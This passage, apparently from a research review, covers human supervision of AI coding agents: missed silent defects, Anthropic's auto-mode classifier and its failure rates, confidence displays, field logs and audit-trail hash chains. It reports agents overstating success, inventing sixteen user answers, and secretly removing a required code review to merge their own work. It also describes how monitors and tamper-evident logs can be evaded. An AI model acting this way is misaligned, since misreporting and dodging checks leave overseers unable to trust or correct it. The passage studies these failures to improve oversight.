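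Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Repairing a defect takes time, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have made the failed reviews succeed. Participants spent a larger share of the successful reviews not typing, and may have been reading and thinking during that time. A supervisor who judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore underrate the successful ones.

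Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they fixed the defect. But finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. The ratings were also useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

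### After a visible failure

People fix a task when it visibly fails, and the failure might also make them more careful with the next one. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more alert but that one success was enough to undo the effect.

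The evidence for this is weak, because only six people contributed to the group with a correct task in between. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but a fading effect doesn't fully explain the numbers. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If their alertness had only returned to normal, they should have fixed about four of the 11 defects, but they fixed one. Overall, they detected about 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure.

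Finding a bad patch may therefore not make an engineer more careful for the rest of the day. She could still use the discovery to choose what to inspect next, such as the agent's other work in the same repository.

### Approving commands one at a time

Step-by-step approval can prevent harm only if the person reads each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people do, with 1,053 paid testers. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. That command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

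The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces most requests for approval, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. These figures determine the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
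| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that auto mode missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch. This supports the earlier suspicion that a reviewer's detection rate on flagged failures overestimates their detection rate on silent ones.

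The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the experiments on rare targets, since each session contained only one planted command among many ordinary requests. The decline could also be because the people who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for developers in general. The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had none of their own code or data to lose. They knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, but not what it was evaluating. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own database, although people approve nearly all such requests in everyday use.

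Detection rates also need to be read alongside false alarms, because a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%, but Anthropic's published comparison covers only the dangerous commands. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, as it was about to make auto mode the default for many customers. Even so, the gap of 800 to six is so large that these limitations mostly affect the exact percentages, and routine approval still doesn't look like an effective safeguard.

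### How auto mode decides what reaches a person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check, which lets some actions through without examining them individually. These include reading and searching files, actions the user has allowed in advance through narrow rules, and edits to files inside the project, which developers can review and undo through version control. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost anything through.

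All other actions go to a classifier, a separate language model call that decides whether to block them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This means the agent's explanations can't sway the decision, and malicious instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, a slower second pass reasons about the case and makes the final decision. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user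 wanted. With so few cases, the true figure for both passes together could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

A blocked action normally goes back to the agent first, along with the reason. The agent then tries to find a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it has no interface for asking someone, it stops.

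Auto mode is therefore a form of exception reporting in which a separate system, as well as the agent, decides when a person should step in. A request that follows three blocked actions is more likely to deserve attention than one of the fifty routine requests a person might get if asked about every command. But the person may have been away for hours and will need to find out what the agent was trying to do.

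In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. Users can reduce this risk by stating what the agent may change or delete.

Later versions of the classifier receive more information, such as whether a repository is public. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of specially designed attacks before one round of improvements and 7% after it. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier figure of 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

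Auto mode looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's authority, which is a different problem from the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. If an agent wrote the faulty refund code into a project file, that would be an ordinary edit and wouldn't reach the classifier. A company can reasonably let auto mode replace most command approvals, but it still needs another way to find work that is harmless to run but wrong.

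### What people make of stated confidence

Most experiments on stated confidence have used single answers from chatbots, which are much easier to review than an hour of an agent's work. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to each answer (its internal confidence), which participants could not see.

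With ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from their explanations. People's judgement was about as good as the weaker flags in the queue of 1,000 tasks. The models are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), so the gaps may be larger or smaller with current models.

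In a second experiment, each answer came with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People's estimates rose and fell with the wording. They also rose with the length of the explanation, even though longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, well-written work report from an agent could likewise increase an engineer's trust without giving the engineer better evidence.

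The researchers then simulated a model whose wording better reflected its internal confidence by keeping only the cases where the two matched. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the answers they chose themselves were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

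This is less of a problem for a supervisor who can send work back. The engineer can reject a patch without knowing how to repair it, and she can run more tests before deciding. A stated doubt is therefore more useful to someone who can investigate it.

In a preregistered experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) found that participants were less likely to rely on an AI's wrong answers to medical questions, and more accurate overall, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Impersonal wording, such as "there is an uncertainty, but", worked less well.

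Small differences in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it used "I'm pretty sure", 68% when it used "I'm fairly sure" and 92% when it began "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each may be based on as few as 25 responses, and the difference between "pretty" and "fairly" could easily be chance. But the overall range is very large, and an agent trained to please its users could learn to use whichever phrase gets its work accepted.

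### More detail and clearer labels

If a single confidence score is too vague, an interface could show which parts of an answer are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the argument, or coloured highlighting of words the model was unsure about.

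| Uncertainty shown | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| For each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| For each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting individual words made people agree with the AI more often, but there was no sign that they did so only when it was right. The AI gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so agreeing more often with both would not improve accuracy.

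People who saw a score for each step also clicked on about 43% fewer of the supplied links than the group with no scores, and made about 28% fewer web searches. They felt less sure of their own answers too. The scores seem to have raised doubts while also taking the place of looking things up. This is a reason to be cautious about showing an engineer a confidence figure for every part of a patch, although accurate figures could help if they led her to run the right test.

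The researchers did not select the scores for accuracy, so the experiment tests the kind of scores users might see in practice. More accurate scores might lead to better decisions.

People also disagree about what such a score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." With an agent, someone could also mistake "80% confident" for "80% finished", so the label should name the event the probability refers to.

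Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot exchange each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The exchanges came with different confidence labels, percentages or sources, or with none of these. These cues had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was. The effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

### Learning from results

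*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI system's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. It also describes an experiment in which displaying confidence made people follow the AI more selectively but did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

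*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that seeing results can improve the checking itself. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better:

| Share of silent-defect tasks | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
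| Some extra check | 92% | 91% |
| A check relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Defect recognised | 31% | 54% |

Everyone received the results, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of practice. Some participants also realised that the tasks contained traps, and knowing this would matter less in ordinary work with fewer defects. Even after seeing the results, participants remained highly confident about the defects they missed in the second round.

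A failed test with an explanation led people to the right action more clearly than the other signals in these experiments, because it showed them a fault they could fix. Confidence figures and tidy summaries changed what people believed and sometimes how much they checked, but rarely helped them find more errors. Showing reviewers the results of past work looks more promising, and a company could test this by comparing reviewers who see those results with reviewers who don't. It could collect the results by randomly checking approved work, including unflagged tasks.

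## Data from real use of coding agents

In the experiments, researchers could count missed failures because they had planted the faults or had tests to run. Ordinary use of coding agents leaves only logs of what people asked for, what the agent did and reported, and how people replied. These logs can show how often agents stop to ask, how often people step in, and whether an agent's report matches its logged actions, but they seldom show whether the finished work was right.

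### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code. In 500,000 interactive sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted the agent more often on complex tasks, but the rate at which it stopped on its own initiative rose faster.

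A model then sorted the reasons for stopping and interrupting. These were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
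| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Experienced users let the agent run without approving its actions more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. The share of sessions run without approval rises from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns interrupted rises from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

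That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users finding the setting that turns off approval requests.

Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, found that developers review approval requests less closely if they watch the agent's output and interrupt when needed. That may be a reasonable trade-off while they are at the screen, but it doesn't help when they are away, such as in a meeting.

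Anthropic also examined individual tool calls by other companies' agents that run on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Approving every step gets less practical as tasks get longer, so people supervise individual steps least closely on complex tasks, where there are probably the most problems to catch.

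### Why more questions need not be well-timed ones

Anthropic takes the extra questions on complex tasks as a sign that the agent has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 simple turns, of which 50 go wrong, and 1,000 complex turns, of which 300 go wrong. It asks a question in 30 of the simple turns and 70 of the complex ones, chosen at random within each group. The agent then asks more than twice as often on complex tasks, as in the real data. But it asks in only about 22 of the 350 turns that go wrong, or 6%, so someone who checked only the turns with questions would miss the other 94%.

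Hathidara's training experiments showed the same difference, since the agent learned to recognise hard tasks better than it learned to recognise failing attempts. To find out whether Claude Code asks questions at the right times, researchers would need to know how the work turned out both when it asked and when it carried on without asking.

Most of the questions agents stop to ask are about what to do next, such as which approach to take or how to get access to a system. A user's answers can prevent mistakes, but the agent can still write a bug afterwards without noticing it.

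### Users raise most of the problems

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had installed a tool that records what their coding agents do. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

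This is the opposite of Anthropic's finding that the agent stops more often than people interrupt it. The users may differ, since these are open-source developers who adopted a new tool early. The studies may also count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarifying question uses Claude Code's dedicated question tool, so they may not have counted questions that the agent asked in ordinary text.

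Users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that something was broken after about 46% of their prompts, which is roughly 15 objections for every question the agent asked. Some objections only added information that the user had left out, so the agent could not have flagged all of them. But an engineer supervising by exception, who waited for the agent to ask, would not have heard about most of what these users objected to.

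### Approving commands and rejecting plans

When Anthropic made auto mode the default for its coding agent in August 2026, it published data on how users respond to the agent's requests. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

Careful reviewers would approve 97% of requests if only 3% of the commands were unsafe, so the 97% figure alone doesn't show that people weren't reading. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention. The 97% figure also covers only the requests that people saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking.

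Plans seem to get more attention. In SWE-chat, finishing a plan made up 0.1% of tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. This makes sense because a plan needs one decision about the whole task, and the engineer can compare it with what she wants without reading code. She may reject a sound plan because it made her think of something better, so the 39% is not an error rate.

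A plan is therefore a good place for an agent to list its assumptions, but an engineer can't know from approving the plan whether the agent carried it out properly.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The same announcement compares the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

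Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, however, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions each way, and the safety system flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of those in auto mode. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. The same would be true whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

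The flagging process might flag auto mode sessions more often if it includes sessions in which auto mode blocked a dangerous action, since these would add to the number of flagged sessions without adding any harm. It might also flag auto mode sessions less often, and then the 6.3% and 2.4% would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions. Users also chose the mode themselves, and people who let an agent work on a live database may choose differently from people trying out a hobby project.

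The experiment with paid testers is therefore stronger evidence that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do, because both were given the same commands. The flagged sessions show, as the experiment couldn't, that serious, unrequested harm happens in real work while a person is nominally approving the agent's actions.

### How often ordinary work reports are wrong

Harmful commands are a small part of what can go wrong with coding agents. An engineer usually wants to know whether she can believe an agent's report that the job is done. A report can be wrong without anyone complaining, so the most useful sample of reports is one that doesn't depend on complaints.

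Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions, selected one work report from each where possible, and kept the 435 suitable reports. One researcher labeled the claims in each report by comparing them with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and another checked the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records supported. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

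By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Some other claims could not be resolved because the records were incomplete, so the true share may be higher.

The 37% does not measure how often the work failed. In another case, an agent added four items to a list of six but wrongly reported that the list now had 14.

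To study the kinds of false claim that agents make, the researchers used a different sample. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had already identified conversations in which developers complained about inaccurate reports. Yang and colleagues kept the cases where the agent then admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported, and were able to classify 339 claims:

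| Kind of claim | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | Raised a limit to 20,000 search results, but the page still asked for 100 |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | Reported 14 pending items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | Said that a tool prints no completion message in a trial run, although it does |
| Evidence from the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% | Called a new fix healthy in production, based on a check of the old version |

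The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one kind.

This sample includes only false claims that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of false claims in reports generally. A user who tries a feature and finds it broken will usually complain, while a wrong explanation of why it now works can easily go unnoticed.

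### A database fix that created no tables

In one case, the agent's report was false even though the agent had done the work it described. A user's server was failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

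The agent examined the routine itself only after the user complained. The routine handled the setup commands in chunks and threw away every chunk because each one began with a comment, so it had created nothing.

The agent correctly reported that the program now called the setup routine, but it wrongly inferred from this that the tables existed. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims of this kind, in which the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked.

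Reading the agent's edit would probably not have exposed the fault, since the new calls looked sensible and the problem was inside the routine they called. Listing the database's tables after running the setup would have exposed it at once. If the agent had reported accurately that the calls were in place but nobody had checked whether the tables appeared, the user would have known what to test.

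After a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user turns. The median was three, and one case in ten took about nine or more. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6. These times leave out the user's own reading, testing and typing, so they are a poor measure of the human effort. They also include repairing or finishing the work, much of which would have been necessary even if the agent had reported honestly.

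A model also labelled 40% of users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. The broken software could account for some of the difference, since the researchers did not match the two groups for how well the work was going.

### Checking each claim against the trace

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built to detect such claims, is the GPT-6 Astra checklist method that did much better than a one-line request. It reads the complete work report and the records made before it, but none of the later complaints. It picks out the claims that the records could confirm or refute, looks up the evidence for each one, and returns a judgement with the evidence attached.

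The kinds of false claim in the table guide the comparison. For a claim of success, the detector looks for evidence that covers everything the agent says it achieved. For a test result, it checks what the test showed and which version of the program it tested. One agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference, and the same model with the one-line request did not.

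The 93.06% macro-F1 score is an average of two others. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of cases found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For unfaithful claims, the detector's precision was 90.93% and its recall was 86.98%, which gives 88.91%. For faithful claims, F1 was 97.21%, and the average of the two is 93.06%. A supervisor will care more about the numbers of claims behind these scores, which follow from the published rates:

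| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector let through were unfaithful, compared with 10% of those that the one-line request let through. This is promising for an engineer who wants to know which sentences of a report to doubt. FaithDetector also gives evidence for each flag, so she can check it quickly.

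Some of the false alarms occurred because FaithDetector required too much proof. In one case, an agent reported that installing a program's components had created a file. The file had not existed before, and the installation normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards.

The detector only checks whether a report agrees with the trace, so it can't catch an agent that misread the task but reported its work truthfully. The researchers labelled the claims from the same records the detector uses, so they and the detector could both miss a false claim if the records don't show why it's false.

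### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues studied a much larger set of conversations, covering problems of every kind. The set combines 5,785 sessions from an early version of SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had saved in public repositories using another tool. A model searched them for episodes where a developer objected to what the agent had done, and a second pass discarded nearly half of these because the conversation didn't support them. Two researchers reviewed a sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

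The agent reported inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes. This was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%), and ahead of faulty code (18%). An episode could involve more than one problem.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes with inaccurate reporting rose, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, so agents' reports did not necessarily get worse. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 turns while the share with inaccurate reporting rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports would have fallen from 20 to 15 per 1,000 turns.

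Command-line sessions became more common over time, and inaccurate reporting was more common in episodes from these sessions (27%) than in those from code editors (20%). Within each type of session, the rise in inaccurate reporting was not statistically significant.

Tang and colleagues also report that, of the problems the conversation showed being resolved, 91.49% were resolved after the developer pushed back and only 2.99% by the agent correcting itself. The way the researchers collected the episodes explains much of this gap. They counted an episode only if a developer objected, so the data exclude any mistake that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained.

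Agents corrected themselves in 20% of the resolved episodes where the problem was a malformed command or a wrong file path. Such mistakes usually trigger an error message, so this fits the earlier finding that agents repair faults that produce a visible error and overlook those that don't.

The same selection affects the damage figures. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and just 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. These figures are reassuring about mistakes that developers caught during the conversation, but they would not include a fault that surfaced in production a month later.

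### The same judge on two sets of sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, used Claude Opus 5 to search about 8,600 transcripts for two kinds of behaviour, whether or not users had objected. Some transcripts came from SWE-chat and others from Transluce's own work. Overselling meant giving a user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the transcript supported. Monitor evasion meant weakening a test, review or other check without the user's permission.

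A case counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant or the consequences were serious. The researchers had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generate arguments against each severe finding before they accepted it.

| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

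The 34.7% figure for overselling is close to that of Yang and colleagues, who found an unfaithful claim in 37% of reports. This is some reassurance about the methods, but both samples come from SWE-chat and the figures measure different things. Overselling counted if it happened anywhere in a session, even if the agent later corrected itself, while Yang and colleagues looked at one report per session.

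The same judge found overselling about six times as often in one column's sessions as in the other's. The tasks, users and models differed, and the study can't show which of these caused the gap. Until someone checks a sample of her agent's sessions, an engineer can't assume that either a third or a twentieth of them will mislead her. In addition, about 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that the judge assessed for overselling used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

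In one severe case, an exception report failed to reach the user. An agent was supposed to ask the user a series of questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all 16 questions came back with empty answers. The agent made up an answer to each one and saved them to a file as the user's decisions. The user then asked "where the answers actually came from". A log that counted only how often the agent asked for guidance would have recorded 16 appropriate requests, with no sign that the agent had invented the answers.

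In one severe case of monitor evasion, an agent removed a repository's requirement that a reviewer approve new code before anyone could merge it, merged its own work and then restored the requirement. It had told the user only that the automated tests had passed and that it was merging. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, perhaps because that user had written unusually detailed review rules, which gave agents more rules to break. The 1.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any other user.

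The judge was better at finding false statements than omissions. It had to check the entire transcript to detect that an agent had skipped a required review and not mentioned it. The researchers chose not to measure some behaviour of this kind. Since omissions made up more than a quarter of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, the overselling rate probably leaves out many misleading reports.

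### Failures that no user noticed

If a developer throws away everything the agent did, the session may never reach SWE-chat, because the tool saves sessions along with the code they produced. Some of the most obvious failures are therefore missing from the data. Silent failures are included, but they look like successes in the logs.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows the limits of judging an agent's work from transcripts. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge of their task, a model classified 91% to 92% of sessions as at least partly successful. A stricter standard required full success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user confirming that it worked. Only 28% to 33% of these users' sessions met it, and even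 those could contain undetected failures.

The security of the finished code is one thing that researchers can check without relying on the user. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on repositories before and after each set of changes that developers had accepted, and counted the new security problems:

| Who wrote the code | New problems per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The developer | 0.12 |
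| The developer and the agent together | 0.15 |
| The agent (over 99% of lines) | 0.47 |

Users had let all of this code through. The agent may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the projects may have differed in ways that affect security and security scanners raise false alarms. Developers also kept a larger share of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything (65%) than when the developer and agent wrote code together (56%). The agent may have done better work in those sessions, or the developers may have checked it less closely. The security figures make the second explanation more plausible.

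A benchmark can reveal failures that the logs miss, because it checks every result whether or not anyone complains. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has agents build on their own code over a series of steps, and a verifier tests the result of each step. Agents failed 65% of the steps. They reported that the step was complete and named no problem in 52% of the failed steps and 73% of the steps that passed.

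Suppose a supervisor flags every step without such a clean report. In 1,000 steps, she would see about 312 of the 650 failures, and the other 338 would be among the roughly 594 unflagged steps. Treated as a two-value score, this flag has an AUROC of about 0.6, hardly better than the weaker flags in the engineer's queue. The choice of model would matter, since the two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps and no other model did so in more than 37%. These steps are harder than most everyday work, so the failure rate won't carry over to that work.

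The benchmark also helps explain why the agents' own checks didn't prevent these reports. An agent that misreads a specification writes tests based on the same misreading, so the tests pass. In many other failures, the agent had evidence of the defect and explained it away. While updating a program from Python 2 to Python 3.14, Claude Fable 5.1 ran a checking tool that flagged 11 methods, and judged all of them acceptable. Someone with access to the trace could have questioned that judgement.

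## How audit trails are built, what they can prove and what the law requires

Someone can question an agent's judgement weeks later only if the trace still exists, contains enough detail and hasn't changed. An audit trail is a trace kept in a way that ensures all three.

### What an entry must contain

Imagine that the software engineer's agent merged a patch into the authentication service in March, and customers started getting locked out in May. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need entries like this:

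| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asked | The engineer's account and the number of the bug report |
| Which agent | Its name, the model version, and the versions of its instructions and tools |
| Tool and parameters | The merge command, with the exact patch and destination |
| Result | The repository's reply and the new version number |
| Approval | Who approved this patch, and when |
| Time and order | 14:02:11, entry 57 |
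| Sources used | The test results and documents the agent had read |
| Delegation | The entry in which another agent requested the work, if one did |

People easily forget to record versions because they seem obvious at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The customer complains months later, and the bank has to find out which model answered, with what settings, and who had approved them. Such facts are often scattered across configuration files, software tools and emails, so the paper's design puts approvals and exceptions to the rules in the same trail as technical changes.

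*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a more detailed entry for each action, with separate records of what the model proposed, what command ran and what changed as a result. In the case of the database fix that created no tables, a record of what changed would have shown that the database was still empty.

The design leaves out the model's written reasoning. This reasoning differs between models and versions, it may contain private information, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. But it may be the only place where an agent explains why it dismissed a warning. A company that logs it should label it as the agent's own account.

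*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact file beforehand, through a separate authorization server. When the agent emails a document to a press address, its log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. The log can show only that the agent's software registered a confirmation under somebody's account.

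A properly recorded approval doesn't show that anyone read the request. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through, and an audit trail would have recorded each of those decisions as a valid approval.

### A chain of three entries

To make later changes detectable, most designs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and with a secure function it is impractical to find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

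h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Take a log with three entries:

1. The engineer asks the agent to fix the login error.
2. The tests run and three fail.
3. The agent merges the patch.

Real hashes are much longer, but let these be 4c1, 9e7 and b20. Somebody later changes entry 2 to say that no tests failed. An auditor then recalculates the hashes from the entries and compares them with the stored ones:

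| What the person changed | Stored hashes | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 only | 4c1, 9e7, b20 | Entry 2 gives 51d instead of 9e7 |
| Entry 2 and its hash | 4c1, 51d, b20 | Entry 3 gives 07a instead of b20 |
| Entry 2 and both later hashes | 4c1, 51d, 07a | Everything matches |

The person must rewrite everything after the change, but a computer can do that in an instant. The auditor can detect the complete rewrite only if somebody else has kept a copy of the original newest hash, b20. Deleting entry 3 leaves a valid chain of two entries, so the auditor needs the same copy to detect that too.

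*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine. The system uses a hash chain, and the paper acknowledges this limit. The copy also has to be outside the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if it runs the append-only log itself. Alternatives include an independent timestamping service or a public log. For internal reviews, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient to keep a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten.

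Entries written since the last outside copy remain exposed. An intruder who breaks in between copies could rewrite them. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a protection against this, which they called forward integrity. In a simple version, the logging machine uses a secret key to compute a tag for each entry, derives the next key from the current one, and erases the current one:

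tag(i) = MAC(k(i), entry i)

k(i+1) = G(k(i))

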